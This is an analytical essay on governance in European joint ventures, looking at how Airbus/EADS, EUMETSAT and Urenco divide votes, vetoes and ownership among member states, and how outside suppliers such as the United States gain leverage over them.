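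The partnership's worst flaw was that the same firms owned Airbus Industrie and supplied it. Each firm negotiated the price of its own sections without disclosing its real costs, so the central managers could not tell which parts were too expensive. COMSAT had a similar advantage when it judged bids for Intelsat. At Airbus all the partners had this advantage, which was fairer but did not reduce the cost.

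### EADS and the shareholders' pact

In July 2000, Aérospatiale-Matra, CASA and the German company DASA merged to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS) (The Local, *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings*, 2012). BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did not join the merger but kept its 20% stake in Airbus until 2006.

The founders carried parity over into the new company. According to FlightGlobal, France and Germany had guaranteed equal holdings, which stood at 22.35% each in 2012, while Spain had 5.45%. The French state shared its side's holding with Lagardère, a French media group, and the carmaker Daimler held most of the German side. A pact bound these shareholders to vote together, and their combined votes came to

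22.35 + 22.35 + 5.45 = 50.15%.

The pact protected France and Germany from each other, because neither could pass anything alone. It did not protect the investors who owned the remaining half, who could not outvote France and Germany when the two agreed.

EADS also had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair.

### The A380's wiring

The merger put the factories under common ownership but left the work where it was. Airbus built sections of the A380, its double-deck airliner, in Germany, Britain, Spain and France, and moved them by ship, barge and road convoy to Toulouse. Each aircraft contained about 500 kilometres of cable, much of it in pre-cut bundles of wires, called harnesses, that came from Hamburg. German and Spanish engineers used an older version of the CATIA design software than their French and British colleagues, and data did not transfer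 reliably between the two versions. When engineers in one country changed the design, the wiring drawings in another were not always updated to match. Workers in Toulouse then found that some harnesses were too short to reach their connectors.

Airbus announced repeated delays to the A380. Singapore Airlines received the first one in October 2007, more than a year late, and later deliveries slipped by about two years. In October 2006 EADS estimated that the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010.

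The balance between France and Germany probably made the problem harder to prevent. The factories had belonged to separate companies with their own systems, and managers who owed their posts to a Franco-German bargain were in a weak position to impose one side's software on the other. But the rivalry does not explain everything, since Boeing's 787, which used sections from suppliers around the world but had no governments to balance, was more than three years late.

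In return for these costs, each country kept skilled jobs and its government had a reason to go on financing new models. The factories were also very hard to close. After the A380 crisis, FlightGlobal reported, France and Germany could not agree on plant closures, and the outsider brought in to impose the restructuring quit after 100 days. Airbus then tried to sell several plants. It sold some and moved most of the remaining French and German ones into two subsidiaries, then took back most of their work in 2022.

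Neither state appears to have moved an established production line out of the other's territory against its will. This is weak evidence that dispersing plants works as a safeguard, because neither state had the power to order such a move. There is better evidence that the dispersed plants restrained the managers, who wanted closures and mostly did not get them. The managers had more freedom to expand, and Airbus opened assembly lines for its best-selling aircraft in China in 2008 and in Alabama in 2015.

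### Why EADS abolished the paired posts

Many people blamed EADS's paired French and German posts for slow decisions and inefficiency, according to DW's *EADS Streamlined* (2007). On 16 July 2007, President Nicolas Sarkozy and Chancellor Angela Merkel presented a simpler structure in Toulouse. Rüdiger Grube, a German, became the only chairman, and Louis Gallois, a Frenchman, the only chief executive. Thomas Enders, previously Gallois's German counterpart, took over Airbus. The two leaders' role in the announcement suggests that EADS was still far from being an ordinary company.

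In *Changes in management and leadership structure* (2007), EADS promised both "the best man for the job" and balance among the founding shareholders. These aims are hard to reconcile. HeraldNet's *EADS drops power sharing* (2007) reported that the three top posts would alternate between the countries every five years. France and Germany would now divide the posts between them instead of sharing each one.

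The reform gave the chief executive more authority, letting him approve investments below €350 million and appoint the managers of most subsidiaries. The board would have eleven members, four of them independent, and would decide most questions by simple majority. But the French and the German shareholders' directors still both had to approve the appointment of the chairman and the two chief executives, as well as major strategic and investment decisions. Each side had two such directors, who together could block any of these decisions.

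People also continued to count managers by nationality. According to DW, a French trade unionist complained publicly that the new board had six Germans and only two French managers. Gallois said the company, which still had headquarters in both Paris and Munich, would one day have to agree on a single office.

### The failed merger with BAE Systems

In September 2012, EADS and BAE Systems disclosed plans to merge, with EADS shareholders owning 60% of the combined group. Both companies' managers wanted the deal but abandoned it on 10 October. Many press reports blamed Merkel's government, which feared that Germany would lose jobs and influence in a group run largely from France and Britain.

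The decision was probably not Germany's alone. According to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to news articles, France and Germany's effective veto over EADS's strategy contributed to the failure. The British government wanted limits on the French and German state holdings, and BAE's largest shareholder had doubts about the deal. Any of these objections might have been enough to stop it.

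If the reports about Germany are right, parity worked as its designers intended. Germany expected the merger to leave it weaker and was able to stop it, even though it had no majority and the company's managers were in favour. The veto did not let Germany run EADS, so this was not capture. But such a safeguard can block a merger that might have benefited everyone just as effectively as a takeover by the other side.

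### The 2013 reform

On 5 December 2012, eight weeks after the merger failed, the shareholders agreed to dissolve the pact. They did so partly because of the failed merger, but also because Daimler and Lagardère wanted to sell their shares, and the old arrangement could not continue without them. The three states would reduce their joint votes from just above 50% to less than 30%, according to KfW (2013), the German state bank that bought shares on Berlin's behalf. Dutch law requires shareholders acting together to offer to buy everyone else's shares once they reach 30%, and it applies here because the company's registered office is in Amsterdam. France and Germany aimed for 12% each and Spain for 4%. At the end of 2025, France and Germany each held 11% and Spain held 4%, according to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026).

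The best-known part of the reform is a 15% ceiling, which Airbus' *Proposed Articles of Association* (2015) set out in detail. It limits both ownership and votes, for single shareholders and for groups acting together. When the company learns that a shareholder is above the ceiling, it must send a notice requiring the shareholder to get back below it. On receiving the notice, the shareholder loses the votes and dividends on the excess shares. If it has not complied within fourteen days of the notice's date, it loses them on all its shares. The company can then transfer the excess shares to a Dutch foundation, which exercises the votes and must sell the shares within a fixed time, while the original owner keeps only the economic rights. The owner therefore has to give up the excess shares, whereas Intelsat's ceiling reduced the votes a member could cast but let it keep its investment.

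The 15% ceiling has two exemptions. A bidder may exceed it if its public offer brings its holding to at least 80% of the shares. Groups that together already held more than 15% on 2 April 2013 are also exempt, and their members are covered for as long as they stay in the group. The three governments fit this description, so the ceiling mainly restrains newcomers. The Dutch takeover rule and the governments' agreement with each other restrain the governments. EADS had some reason to worry about newcomers, because the Russian state bank VTB had bought about 5% of its shares in 2006, when officials in Moscow were talking of a larger role. No shareholder appears to have tried to cross the ceiling, so it is hard to say how well it would work if one did.

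The reform formally abolished the vetoes, but the amendment rule leaves the three states with something close to one. Changes to the ceiling, the location of the registered office, the nomination of directors or the limit on large share issues require 75% of the votes cast. The states together hold 26%, so they can defeat such a change even if every other shareholder votes for it. France and Germany, with 22%, can do so without Spain whenever turnout is below 88%. In 2012 the states also agreed to all vote against changes to certain governance rules if any one of them asked (Airbus, 2012). Spain, with a stake of only 4%, can therefore call on the full 26% to block changes to those rules.

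The same threshold also affects mergers. The articles do not allow the company to issue more than €500 million of new shares at a time without first offering them to existing shareholders. A large merger paid for in new shares would probably require changing that article. The three states could block the change if they voted together, but Germany could no longer count on blocking it alone.

### Who sits on the board

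EADS's *Documentation for the Extraordinary General Meeting* (2013) describes a board of twelve. No shareholder has a special right to appoint directors, active civil servants may not serve, and at least nine directors must be independent. France and Germany can still block some directors, because EADS agreed to place sensitive military assets in a "national defence company" for each country. Each state can refuse consent to the three outside directors EADS proposes for that state's company. Two of the three also sit on the main board, so four of the twelve main directors need French or German approval.

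The Airbus board needs eight votes to appoint or dismiss the chairman or chief executive, move the operational headquarters, form a strategic alliance or invest more than €800 million. The drafters seem to have chosen the numbers so that the four directors whom the states approve cannot block the others. There are exactly eight other directors, so they have enough votes if they all agree. The four cannot block a decision by staying away either. A meeting on these matters needs ten directors present or represented, but if too few attend, eight are enough at the next one.

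The rules protect offices better than factories. The board can move existing production by a simple majority, which is seven votes with a full board, even when the work is important to the whole group. A state that wants to keep its plants therefore has to rely on the cost of moving them and on political pressure. The rules on the nationality and residence of directors and senior executives have the strongest protection. The board can change them only by a unanimous vote with no more than one member absent, so any single director can block a change.

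Under the rules, the board must also preserve the existing balance of nationalities, in line with where the main factories are. In 2013 the nominating committee recommended a French chairman, Denis Ranque, to serve alongside the German chief executive, Enders. By 2025 the nationalities were reversed, with René Obermann, a German, as chairman and Guillaume Faury, a Frenchman, as chief executive. The company still paired a French and a German leader, although the pact that required this had ended. In April 2026 Airbus announced that Amparo Moraleda would succeed Obermann on 1 October (*All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM*, 2026). She is Spanish, and her appointment is better evidence than the articles of association that national quotas at the top have weakened.

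Enders said in 2012 that particular shareholders would no longer interfere in the company's operations. The credit-rating agency Moody's evidently expected the states to be more distant after giving up some control. Space War reported that Moody's lowered EADS's rating by one notch because it considered government support less likely.

France kept more influence over EADS than its shareholding, which was equal to Germany's, suggests. The Local reported that France's separate security agreement with EADS was expected to cover ballistic missiles. EADS also owned 46% of Dassault Aviation, the French maker of fighter aircraft, and promised to consult the French state before voting those shares and to offer them to the state first if it decided to sell.

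### An American refusal

These arrangements governed relations among the members but could not control a state outside the company. In November 2005 Spain agreed to sell Venezuela twelve military transport and patrol aircraft made by CASA, by then the Spanish part of EADS. The aircraft contained American components, which remain subject to American export law after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product. In January 2006 the United States refused an export licence because of its hostility to Hugo Chávez's government. Spain looked for substitute parts, but they would have made the aircraft too expensive, and the sale collapsed later that year.

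The United States had no EADS shares and no seat on the board, but, as with the Symphonie satellites, it controlled an input that the buyer could not quickly replace. Europe eventually responded to the Symphonie refusal by building the Ariane rocket. An aircraft, however, contains thousands of bought-in parts, and replacing every American one would add cost to every sale to save a few. The case also shows that spreading production across countries gives limited protection, because factories in four countries all depended on some of the same foreign suppliers.

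### The fighter that France and Germany abandoned

In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), centred on a fighter to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter. Spain joined later. The governments named Dassault as lead company for the aircraft but divided the work into national shares, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. Dassault's head, Éric Trappier, complained that he could not lead a project in which Airbus had twice Dassault's weight, and he wanted to choose suppliers himself. Many in Germany saw this as an attempt to take over a project they were helping to pay for.

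On 8 June 2026, the French and German governments announced that they were abandoning the joint fighter. Airbus and Dassault had agreed to work together eight years earlier, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*. Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reports that a French presidential official said German authorities had concluded they could not press the companies any further.

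Dassault had a motive to take control and much of the knowledge it needed, since it had already built a complete fighter. Airbus's weight in the project and Germany's freedom to leave stopped it. Equal rights had worked in the airliner business because no partner could build the aircraft alone, so the partners had to settle each quarrel by compromise. Trappier insisted that Dassault could build the future fighter by itself. The French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested would support further French work on a fighter through 2040. The French side therefore had little to lose by separating, and less reason to compromise than the airliner partners had.

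Airbus also had alternatives to FCAS. Within two days of FCAS's collapse, Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reported a new fighter project led by Airbus with German backing. By late October, the company was looking at the rival programme of Britain, Japan and Italy, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). No member took control of FCAS, but the members no longer have a joint aircraft.

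### A satellite company with three owners

Airbus is attempting a different balance in space with Thales of France and Leonardo of Italy. On 23 October 2025, the three companies signed a memorandum to combine their satellite businesses, a plan known as Project Bromo. Airbus (2025) gave Europe's "strategic autonomy" as an aim. *European Defense giants Airbus, Thales and Leonardo announce space merger* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the new company would have about 25,000 employees and would not develop rockets. Airbus would own 35% and its partners 32.5% each. Together the partners would hold 65%, so Airbus would not have a majority, although Taylor calls it the majority owner.

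The value of Airbus's extra 2.5 points depends on the voting rule. If owners voted by share under simple majority rule, any two could outvote the third, and all three would have equal power. If a decision needed two-thirds, Airbus could pass it with either partner (67.5%), but the partners could not pass it without Airbus (65%). Airbus would then have a veto and 60% of the power on the Banzhaf index, against 20% for each of the others. The three firms have announced joint control with balanced governance, which suggests that important decisions will need all of them to agree. Unanimity would remove Airbus's advantage and bring back the risk of deadlock.

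The governments' shareholdings in these firms are less balanced. France owns about a quarter of Thales as well as 11% of Airbus, and Italy owns about 30% of Leonardo. Germany's only stake among these firms is its 11% of Airbus, where the 2013 reform prevents it from giving the board instructions. If Paris and Berlin disagree over where to build satellites, Germany will have to rely on its own space contracts and the factories in its territory.

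The venture still needed clearance from the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the idea in September 2026, before the companies had formally notified the Commission, according to Euractiv's *Fusion des géants européens du spatial*. In mid-October, Mukhina reported plans for a quick approval in *EU fast-tracks merger of three European firms into one SpaceX rival* (2026). Three days later, the German aviation site aero.de reported that the Commission would approve the venture, in *EU-Kommission will "Project Bromo" durchwinken* (2026).

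## EUMETSAT and the double count of states and contributions

EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite organisation, has thirty member states, and the largest contributor pays about 170 times as much as the smallest. Each state has one vote, but for many decisions EUMETSAT counts the votes twice, once by state and once by financial contribution. Its members were too unequal for the parity that France and Germany relied on at Airbus, and its founders did not copy Intelsat's weighted votes.

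EUMETSAT's founding convention opened for signature in May 1983 and took effect in June 1986. The organization runs two main families of satellites. Meteosat satellites stay above the equator and photograph Europe and Africa every ten or fifteen minutes. Metop satellites pass over the poles and measure temperature and humidity around the globe for weather forecasting models. The members are 25 of the 27 EU states plus Britain, Turkey, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. Each sends up to two representatives to the Council, the governing body, and one should come from the national weather service.

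Contributions are based on national income averaged over three years, and the scale is updated every three years. On the scale that EUMETSAT (2026) lists for 2024 to 2026, Germany pays 19.88%, France 13.61%, Britain 13.38%, Italy 9.76%, Spain 6.58% and Iceland 0.12%. Since the shares come from income statistics, a member cannot buy more weight by offering more money.

### Five majorities

The amended convention, in EUMETSAT's *Basic Documents* (2026), sets a different majority for each of five groups of decisions. The table assumes that all thirty members vote.

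| Examples of decisions | States needed | Contributions needed |
|---|---|---|
| New mandatory programme, new member, cost overrun above 10% | 30 | 100% |
| Data policy, staff rules, moving the headquarters | 20 | two-thirds |
| Annual budget, cost overrun up to 10% | 15 | two-thirds |
| Choice of Director-General, technical specifications of satellites | 20 | no count |
| Senior staff, anything the convention does not mention | 16 | no count |

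The count of states includes only those that vote for or against a proposal, but the count of contributions is a share of the total, which includes the contributions of states that abstain. A large contributor that abstains therefore makes the proposal harder to pass, almost as if it had voted no.

Germany cannot block a double majority alone, because it would need more than a third of the contributions. With one large partner it comes very close to the line:

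Germany + France = 19.88 + 13.61 = 33.49%, leaving the others 66.51%;

Germany + Britain = 19.88 + 13.38 = 33.26%, leaving the others 66.74%.

The other states need 66.67% of contributions to pass a budget, so Germany and France can block one together. Germany and Britain need a third state, but even Iceland would be enough. France, Britain and Spain can also block a budget, with 33.57%. Germany and France exceed the blocking threshold by 0.16 percentage points, so the next contribution scale, due in January 2027, could end their joint veto without any negotiation over it.

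The small states have more power over appointments than over money. The twenty smallest contributors together pay 19.4% of contributions, slightly less than Germany alone, yet they have enough votes to choose the Director-General against the wishes of the ten states that pay the rest. They could also set the technical specifications of a satellite, but they could not make the others pay for it, because any measure with a financial impact on a mandatory programme needs the support of states that pay two-thirds of the contributions. The six largest contributors together pay 67.7%, which satisfies the count by contributions, but they need nine more states to pass a budget and fourteen more to change the data policy.

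A bloc of EU members would be more powerful than either group. The 25 EU states pay 77.3% of contributions, so if they voted together they could pass everything that does not require unanimity. The other five members could not stop them, even though they include Britain, the third-largest contributor. The convention does not oblige EU states to vote together, and they sit in the Council as separate members. However, the EU is also a large customer of EUMETSAT, which operates satellites for the EU's Copernicus environmental programme.

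### What unanimity protects and what it costs

The unanimity rule is the main protection for the five non-EU members. EUMETSAT needs every member's consent to start a new generation of mandatory satellites or to take on work for an outside body such as the EU.

The drawback is slow decisions. An extension of the current Meteosat programme came before the Council in December 2017, but the members did not adopt it until February 2020. The resolution on EPS-Sterna, a planned constellation of small polar satellites, is numbered from a 2024 meeting, but the programme was approved only in January 2026. These delays don't necessarily mean that anyone objected, since a government may have to secure the money at home before it can vote. Changing the convention takes even longer. The Council recommended the present voting rules in June 1991, but they took effect only in November 2000 because every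 member had to accept them in writing. This requirement also prevents a majority from rewriting the rules to suit itself.

The convention also limits the harm a budget veto can do. If the members have not agreed a budget by the start of the year, the Director-General can spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, within the limits of the new draft, and the members must keep paying. Germany and France could delay new spending by refusing to vote for a budget, but could not shut down the satellites that way.

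The members also capped what an outvoted state must pay. Once a state has agreed to a mandatory programme, the others cannot make it pay more than 110% of its agreed contribution without its consent. Leaving is slow because a departing state remains in each programme until it ends, and spending on the second generation of Metop satellites is planned into the 2040s.

Germany has one advantage that the voting rules do not show. If a departure raises every other member's contribution by more than a fifth, EUMETSAT dissolves unless the remaining members decide otherwise, and that decision must be unanimous. Germany's departure would multiply the other contributions by

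1 ÷ (1 − 0.1988) = 1.25,

an increase of about 25%. France's would raise them by 16%. Germany is therefore the only member that could trigger this clause by leaving alone. The long notice period weakens the threat, but it would still matter when members were deciding whether to build the next generation.

### Optional programmes and the 30% ceiling

Members must take part in the mandatory programmes, which include the main Meteosat and Metop satellites, but can stay out of optional ones. An optional programme begins once at least a third of the members have signed up and their pledges cover 90% of the cost. If part of the cost is still uncovered a year later, the participants divide it in proportion to their contributions, unless they all agree on another solution.

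EUMETSAT has used this arrangement for three programmes in the Jason series, whose satellites measure the height of the sea. Participants can depart from the income scale. In Jason-3, France paid 21.95% and Germany 13.17%, though Germany usually pays more. France had a particular interest in the project because its space agency, CNES, supplied the body of the satellite.

The voting rule for optional programmes favours the large contributors. A decision needs the support of only one-third of the participating states, but those states must provide two-thirds of the contributions. In Jason-CS, the most recent of the three, Germany, France, Britain and Italy pay 67.7% between them. With any two of the other thirteen participants, they can overrule the remaining eleven. But those eleven chose to join, and nobody can amend the programme's founding declaration without their agreement.

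A state that stays out of an optional programme pays nothing towards it and loses very little, because the Jason data are free to everyone. This makes being outvoted much less serious, but it also encourages states to let others pay, which may be one reason the optional programmes have been small. EUMETSAT budgeted €111 million for Jason-CS at 2015 prices, compared with about €3.5 billion for the second generation of Metop satellites, which is mandatory.

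Optional programmes also cap each participant's vote at 30% of the contributions, even if it pays more. This is below the one-third needed to block a decision, whereas Intelsat's 40% ceiling was above it. However, Intelsat divided a large member's excess votes among the other Governors, and the EUMETSAT convention has no such rule. If one state paid 40%, the others would have only 60% between them, which could still fall short of the required two-thirds of contributions and leave the large state with a veto despite the ceiling. The members have not had to settle this point because the ceiling has never reduced anyone's vote. The largest contribution in any of the three programmes was Germany's 26.4% in Jason-2.

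### Who builds and who operates

EUMETSAT has its own staff, who may not take instructions from any government, whereas at Intelsat one member's national company wrote the specifications and ran the satellites. EUMETSAT also cannot reserve a post for a particular nationality, whereas EADS reserved its top posts that way.

EUMETSAT leaves most satellite development to the European Space Agency (ESA), a separate intergovernmental organisation with many of the same members. ESA develops the first satellite of a new type, and EUMETSAT contributes a fixed amount to the cost. EUMETSAT then pays for the later copies, the launches and the ground systems, and operates the satellites. The second generation of Metop will have six satellites, two of them prototypes developed through ESA. The Council controls the document that sets out users' needs, and the engineers must base their specifications on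 it. This arrangement gives the operator less room to steer the members towards a design that suits its own industry.

National industries still have a stake in the result. The German space agency, DLR, provides the main imager for the new Metop satellites, and its French counterpart, CNES, provides an infrared sounder, which measures temperature and humidity at different heights. EUMETSAT contributes to the development of both instruments and buys the later copies. Germany and France, the two largest contributors, therefore have important suppliers in the programme, and such contracts are probably the most valuable thing a member could gain from more control.

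Germany also hosts EUMETSAT's headquarters and main control centre in Darmstadt, where the organisation has legal immunities. A backup centre elsewhere can command the polar satellites if the main one fails. Eight specialised centres, which EUMETSAT describes as led by national weather services, turn the measurements into datasets and maps. Losing one of these eight would affect some products but would not stop the satellites.

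The polar satellites send their data to two main sites, Svalbard in the Norwegian Arctic and McMurdo in Antarctica. EUMETSAT provides the antennas at Svalbard for itself and its American partner, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and NOAA provides those at McMurdo for both. If NOAA closed McMurdo to EUMETSAT, EUMETSAT could still collect its data at Svalbard, but some of it would arrive later. NOAA would have to consider its own reliance on Svalbard before doing so.

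### American instruments and the right to withhold data

The United States is not a member of EUMETSAT, but it supplied four of the eleven instruments on the first generation of Metop satellites and obtained the right to have their data withheld in a crisis or war. In the early 2000s NOAA and the US Defense Department were merging their weather-satellite systems, and SpaceNews reported that this had brought military concerns into the negotiations. The two agencies signed a Data Denial Implementation Plan in February 2006.

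Under the plan, NOAA sends EUMETSAT's Director-General a request specifying which data to withhold and from which users or regions, according to EUMETSAT's *EPS Data Denial Guide* (2009). EUMETSAT then encrypts the satellite's direct broadcast, issues new keys to the users still allowed to receive it, and restricts access to the same data on its other distribution service. Lars Prahm, then Director-General, said that EUMETSAT could cut off individual users almost at once. EUMETSAT alone runs the key system, so custody is not split. NOAA has the legal right to demand denial but depends on EUMETSAT to carry it out.

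The members negotiated several exemptions:

- Public users on agreed lists, mainly national weather services and defence authorities, keep their access in the United States and in EUMETSAT's member and cooperating states.
- Data more than three hours old remain available to everyone.
- Data from the European instruments are not covered.

Prahm told SpaceNews that NOAA had a "unilateral right" to order a denial of data to users outside the protected group. The Council does not vote on such a denial. A private forecaster in a member state or a national weather service outside the member states could lose access. Users whom NOAA had not named might also lose data for up to 36 hours while they waited for new keys. The current policy (EUMETSAT, 2025) limits a denial in principle to 120 days unless it is explicitly extended, but does not specify who may extend it.

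There is no public record of the United States using this right. EUMETSAT planned to notify users of any denial, so a broad denial would have been hard to hide, though one that affected only a few users might have gone unnoticed. Greg Withee, the NOAA official responsible for satellites, said in 2006 that he hoped the agencies would never need it.

As with the Symphonie launch and the aircraft for Venezuela, the United States gained power by supplying a part, without needing a vote. This time the Europeans negotiated limits before they became dependent. They protected their own governments first, and most of the risk fell on people who were not represented in the negotiations.

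The right is now expiring with the older satellites. The second generation of Metop, first launched in August 2025, carries European instruments in place of NOAA's. The *Agreement Between the United States National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration* and EUMETSAT, which set the terms for this generation in December 2015, contains no denial clause. EUMETSAT's data policy keeps the clause only for the older satellites. It is unclear whether the Europeans replaced the American instruments partly to escape it.

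### The American cuts of 2025

Europe still depends on American satellites for part of its data. Under the 2015 agreement, EUMETSAT covers the mid-morning orbit and NOAA the afternoon one, while older US military satellites cover the early morning. Forecasters on both sides of the Atlantic use all of them. EUMETSAT's members approve the full cost of a programme at the start, but NOAA has to ask Congress for money every year. Either agency may end the agreement over funding difficulties they cannot resolve, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both agree. EUMETSAT therefore cannot compel NOAA to keep its half of the system running.

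Two decisions under the second Trump administration exposed this weakness. Scientific American's *NOAA Halts Upkeep of Critical Weather Satellites* reported that NOAA had begun limiting maintenance on two of its polar satellites, which could make forecasts less accurate. The US Navy centre that distributes data from the military satellites was due to stop by the end of July 2025, but it reversed the decision after forecasters protested that they would lose the images during hurricane season, according to SpaceDaily's *Defense Department opts to not end satellite data for storm forecasts*.

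Neither decision appears to have been aimed at Europe or to have ended any part of the partnership, but Europe still needs the data. The denial plan exempted European weather services because its negotiators had expected a deliberate cut-off in wartime. Those exemptions do not protect against a satellite failing for lack of maintenance. The United States does have a practical reason to preserve the exchange, since its own forecasts use the European mid-morning data.

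### Whether any member wanted control

There is only a weak case that EUMETSAT's rules prevented capture, strong as they look on paper, because no member had much to gain from taking control. A weather service needs observations from beyond its own borders, so Germany would gain little by denying data to Poland or France. Control would also bring little profit, since EUMETSAT gives most of its data away and charges a commercial forecaster or broadcaster only €8,000 a year for the most recent restricted Meteosat data.

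Large members have reasons to compete over instruments, contracts and the site of the headquarters, but there is no well-documented dispute in which one of them sought any of these and gave it up because of the double count. Unanimity has probably had more effect, at least on the pace of decisions. EUMETSAT is better evidence that thirty unequal states can finance expensive satellites for decades under these rules than that the rules would restrain a determined member. The United States had the clearest motive to withhold data, but it was outside the Council and obtained the power to do so by agreement with EUMETSAT.

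## Urenco and Eurodif as two ways to share uranium enrichment

EUMETSAT's members had little to gain by denying one another weather data, but enriched uranium is far more sensitive. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3.5% and 5% for most power reactors. The same machines can enrich uranium to about 90%, which is weapons grade, and reaching 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to get there.

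In the early 1970s the United States supplied most of the enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, and two groups of European states decided to produce their own. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed Urenco. Each owned a third, and Urenco eventually had a plant in each country. France led Eurodif, which also included Italy, Belgium, Spain and, from 1975, Iran. Eurodif's only plant was in France.

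### A committee in which any government can refuse

The three Urenco governments signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Under the treaty text in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), each government may take part on equal terms, directly or through companies it nominates. Britain and the Netherlands each hold a one-third share through state-owned companies, while West Germany left its third to industry.

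The treaty separates political control from ownership. Each government has one representative and one vote on a Joint Committee, which takes every decision unanimously and can give the company binding orders. The German government therefore has a full veto without owning a share. Its consent is necessary for:

- any change in the ownership of the joint enterprises;
- the site of any major installation;
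- the export of equipment, materials or information to other countries, and licences to use the technology there;
- inspection arrangements and the rules on secrecy.

The company's board and shareholders handle ordinary business. The committee also approved the main financial terms of large contracts until the plants reached a modest initial capacity.

Because a veto cannot make anyone deliver uranium, the drafters added a duty to supply. The company must do its best to fill orders from customers in the three countries, even if that means building more capacity. If it lacks the money, it must still fill the order provided that the customer's government, or firms in that country, cover the shortfall. A majority therefore cannot cut off one member's fuel supply by refusing to invest. In return, no member may enrich uranium commercially by centrifuge outside the partnership.

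In the early years, Urenco's members quarreled mainly over exports. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament held up a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil because it wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead, and the Dutch government eventually accepted a compromise. The smallest partner could delay the other two and win some concessions, but it did not stop the sale. West Germany opened its own plant at Gronau in 1985, which made it less dependent on Dutch politics.

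### The Khan theft and the sealed centrifuge

The partners also agreed to combine their research, which exposed each country's designs to the others' security failures. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at an Amsterdam laboratory that served Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build the enrichment plant that produced uranium for its nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

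The partnership had made German drawings accessible to an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, though a national programme can also lose its secrets. The Joint Committee's veto over transfers did not prevent this loss because nobody sought the committee's approval.

The partners later found a way to share centrifuges without sharing the knowledge of how to make them. In 2005 the three governments and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff, which let the French company Areva, now Orano, buy half of Urenco's centrifuge manufacturer, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco transferred three decades of know-how to ETC, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and both owners received licences to sell enrichment using the technology.

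ETC builds the centrifuges and supplies them as sealed units. The plant's operator feeds uranium gas in, draws enriched gas off and monitors the machines, but does not learn how to make the rotor or its bearings. France could therefore replace Eurodif's old plant with a centrifuge plant without being able to copy the machines. In the 1992 Treaty of Washington, the three governments had already agreed terms with the United States for a plant in New Mexico.

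Urenco now depends on ETC as well. Urenco states in its 2025 annual report that ETC does the research on core centrifuge technology and supplies the machines for all four of its plants. A host that seized a plant could not easily expand it without ETC. But centrifuges of this type can run for decades with little maintenance, so ETC's refusal to deliver new ones would take a long time to hurt a working plant.

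### What Britain can do at Capenhurst

Urenco's plants are at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. Gronau can perform about 3,400 tonnes of separative work (the standard measure of enrichment) a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). That is enough for 25 to 30 large reactors, although Germany closed its last one in 2023. Each plant can enrich uranium on its own, whereas each Airbus partner makes only part of an aircraft. A member whose partners cut it off would therefore still have a working plant on its territory.

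The same fact means that a host government willing to break the treaty could send police into the plant, and the Joint Committee has no police of its own to stop them. International inspectors would probably notice if the government then began making weapons-grade uranium, but they could not stop it. The treaty commits the members to keep the technology from helping any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, including Germany and the Netherlands. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so this part of the treaty does not restrict it in the same way.

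Britain is now testing those limits. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help rebuild a supply of reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) links the request to doubts about future American supplies. Wyputta's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (2026) reports that Urenco confirmed the request concerned the Capenhurst site.

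The panel concludes that the treaties would allow the plan. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint plants from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine fuel. Britain could also build a separate plant, because the ban on enrichment outside the partnership covers only commercial use. Neither the Joint Committee nor the similar committee under the Treaty of Cardiff has an express power to refuse centrifuges to a member.

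Article IV may be more of an obstacle than the panel allows, because it forbids a member to use information it received from the others for anything except the collaboration, unless they agree otherwise. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch foreign minister stated that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate (Berendsen (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). That reservation could count as the agreement Article IV requires, but the articles of the treaty do not mention it, and the panel found it unclear whether anyone had documented it at the time.

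If Germany disputed the Dutch reading, it could ask for arbitration, but any member can block it by objecting on security grounds. A case about submarine fuel would give Britain an obvious reason to object.

The other members' best remaining leverage is commercial. According to the panel, the Netherlands, Germany or France could block the supply of centrifuges by telling its representatives in ETC's ownership structure how to vote, but the panel expects none of them to do so. The Dutch cabinet has written that the British plan contributes to allied security, and France uses enriched uranium from its own ETC centrifuges in naval reactors. The German government had made no public statement by July.

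Britain may turn the civilian partnership's technology to military use without a vote in Urenco's Joint Committee, because the drafters did not include that decision among those the committee votes on. Britain has not captured Urenco, since it is not trying to run the company or cut off its partners.

### The shares that nobody sold

The committee's control over ownership mattered more. In 2013 every owner was considering a sale. According to *British government to sell stake in Urenco*, the British government wanted to sell its stake to reduce public debt, provided that the deal met its security conditions. The Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) set similar conditions and reported that the German shareholders, the energy companies RWE and E.ON, had decided to consider selling too.

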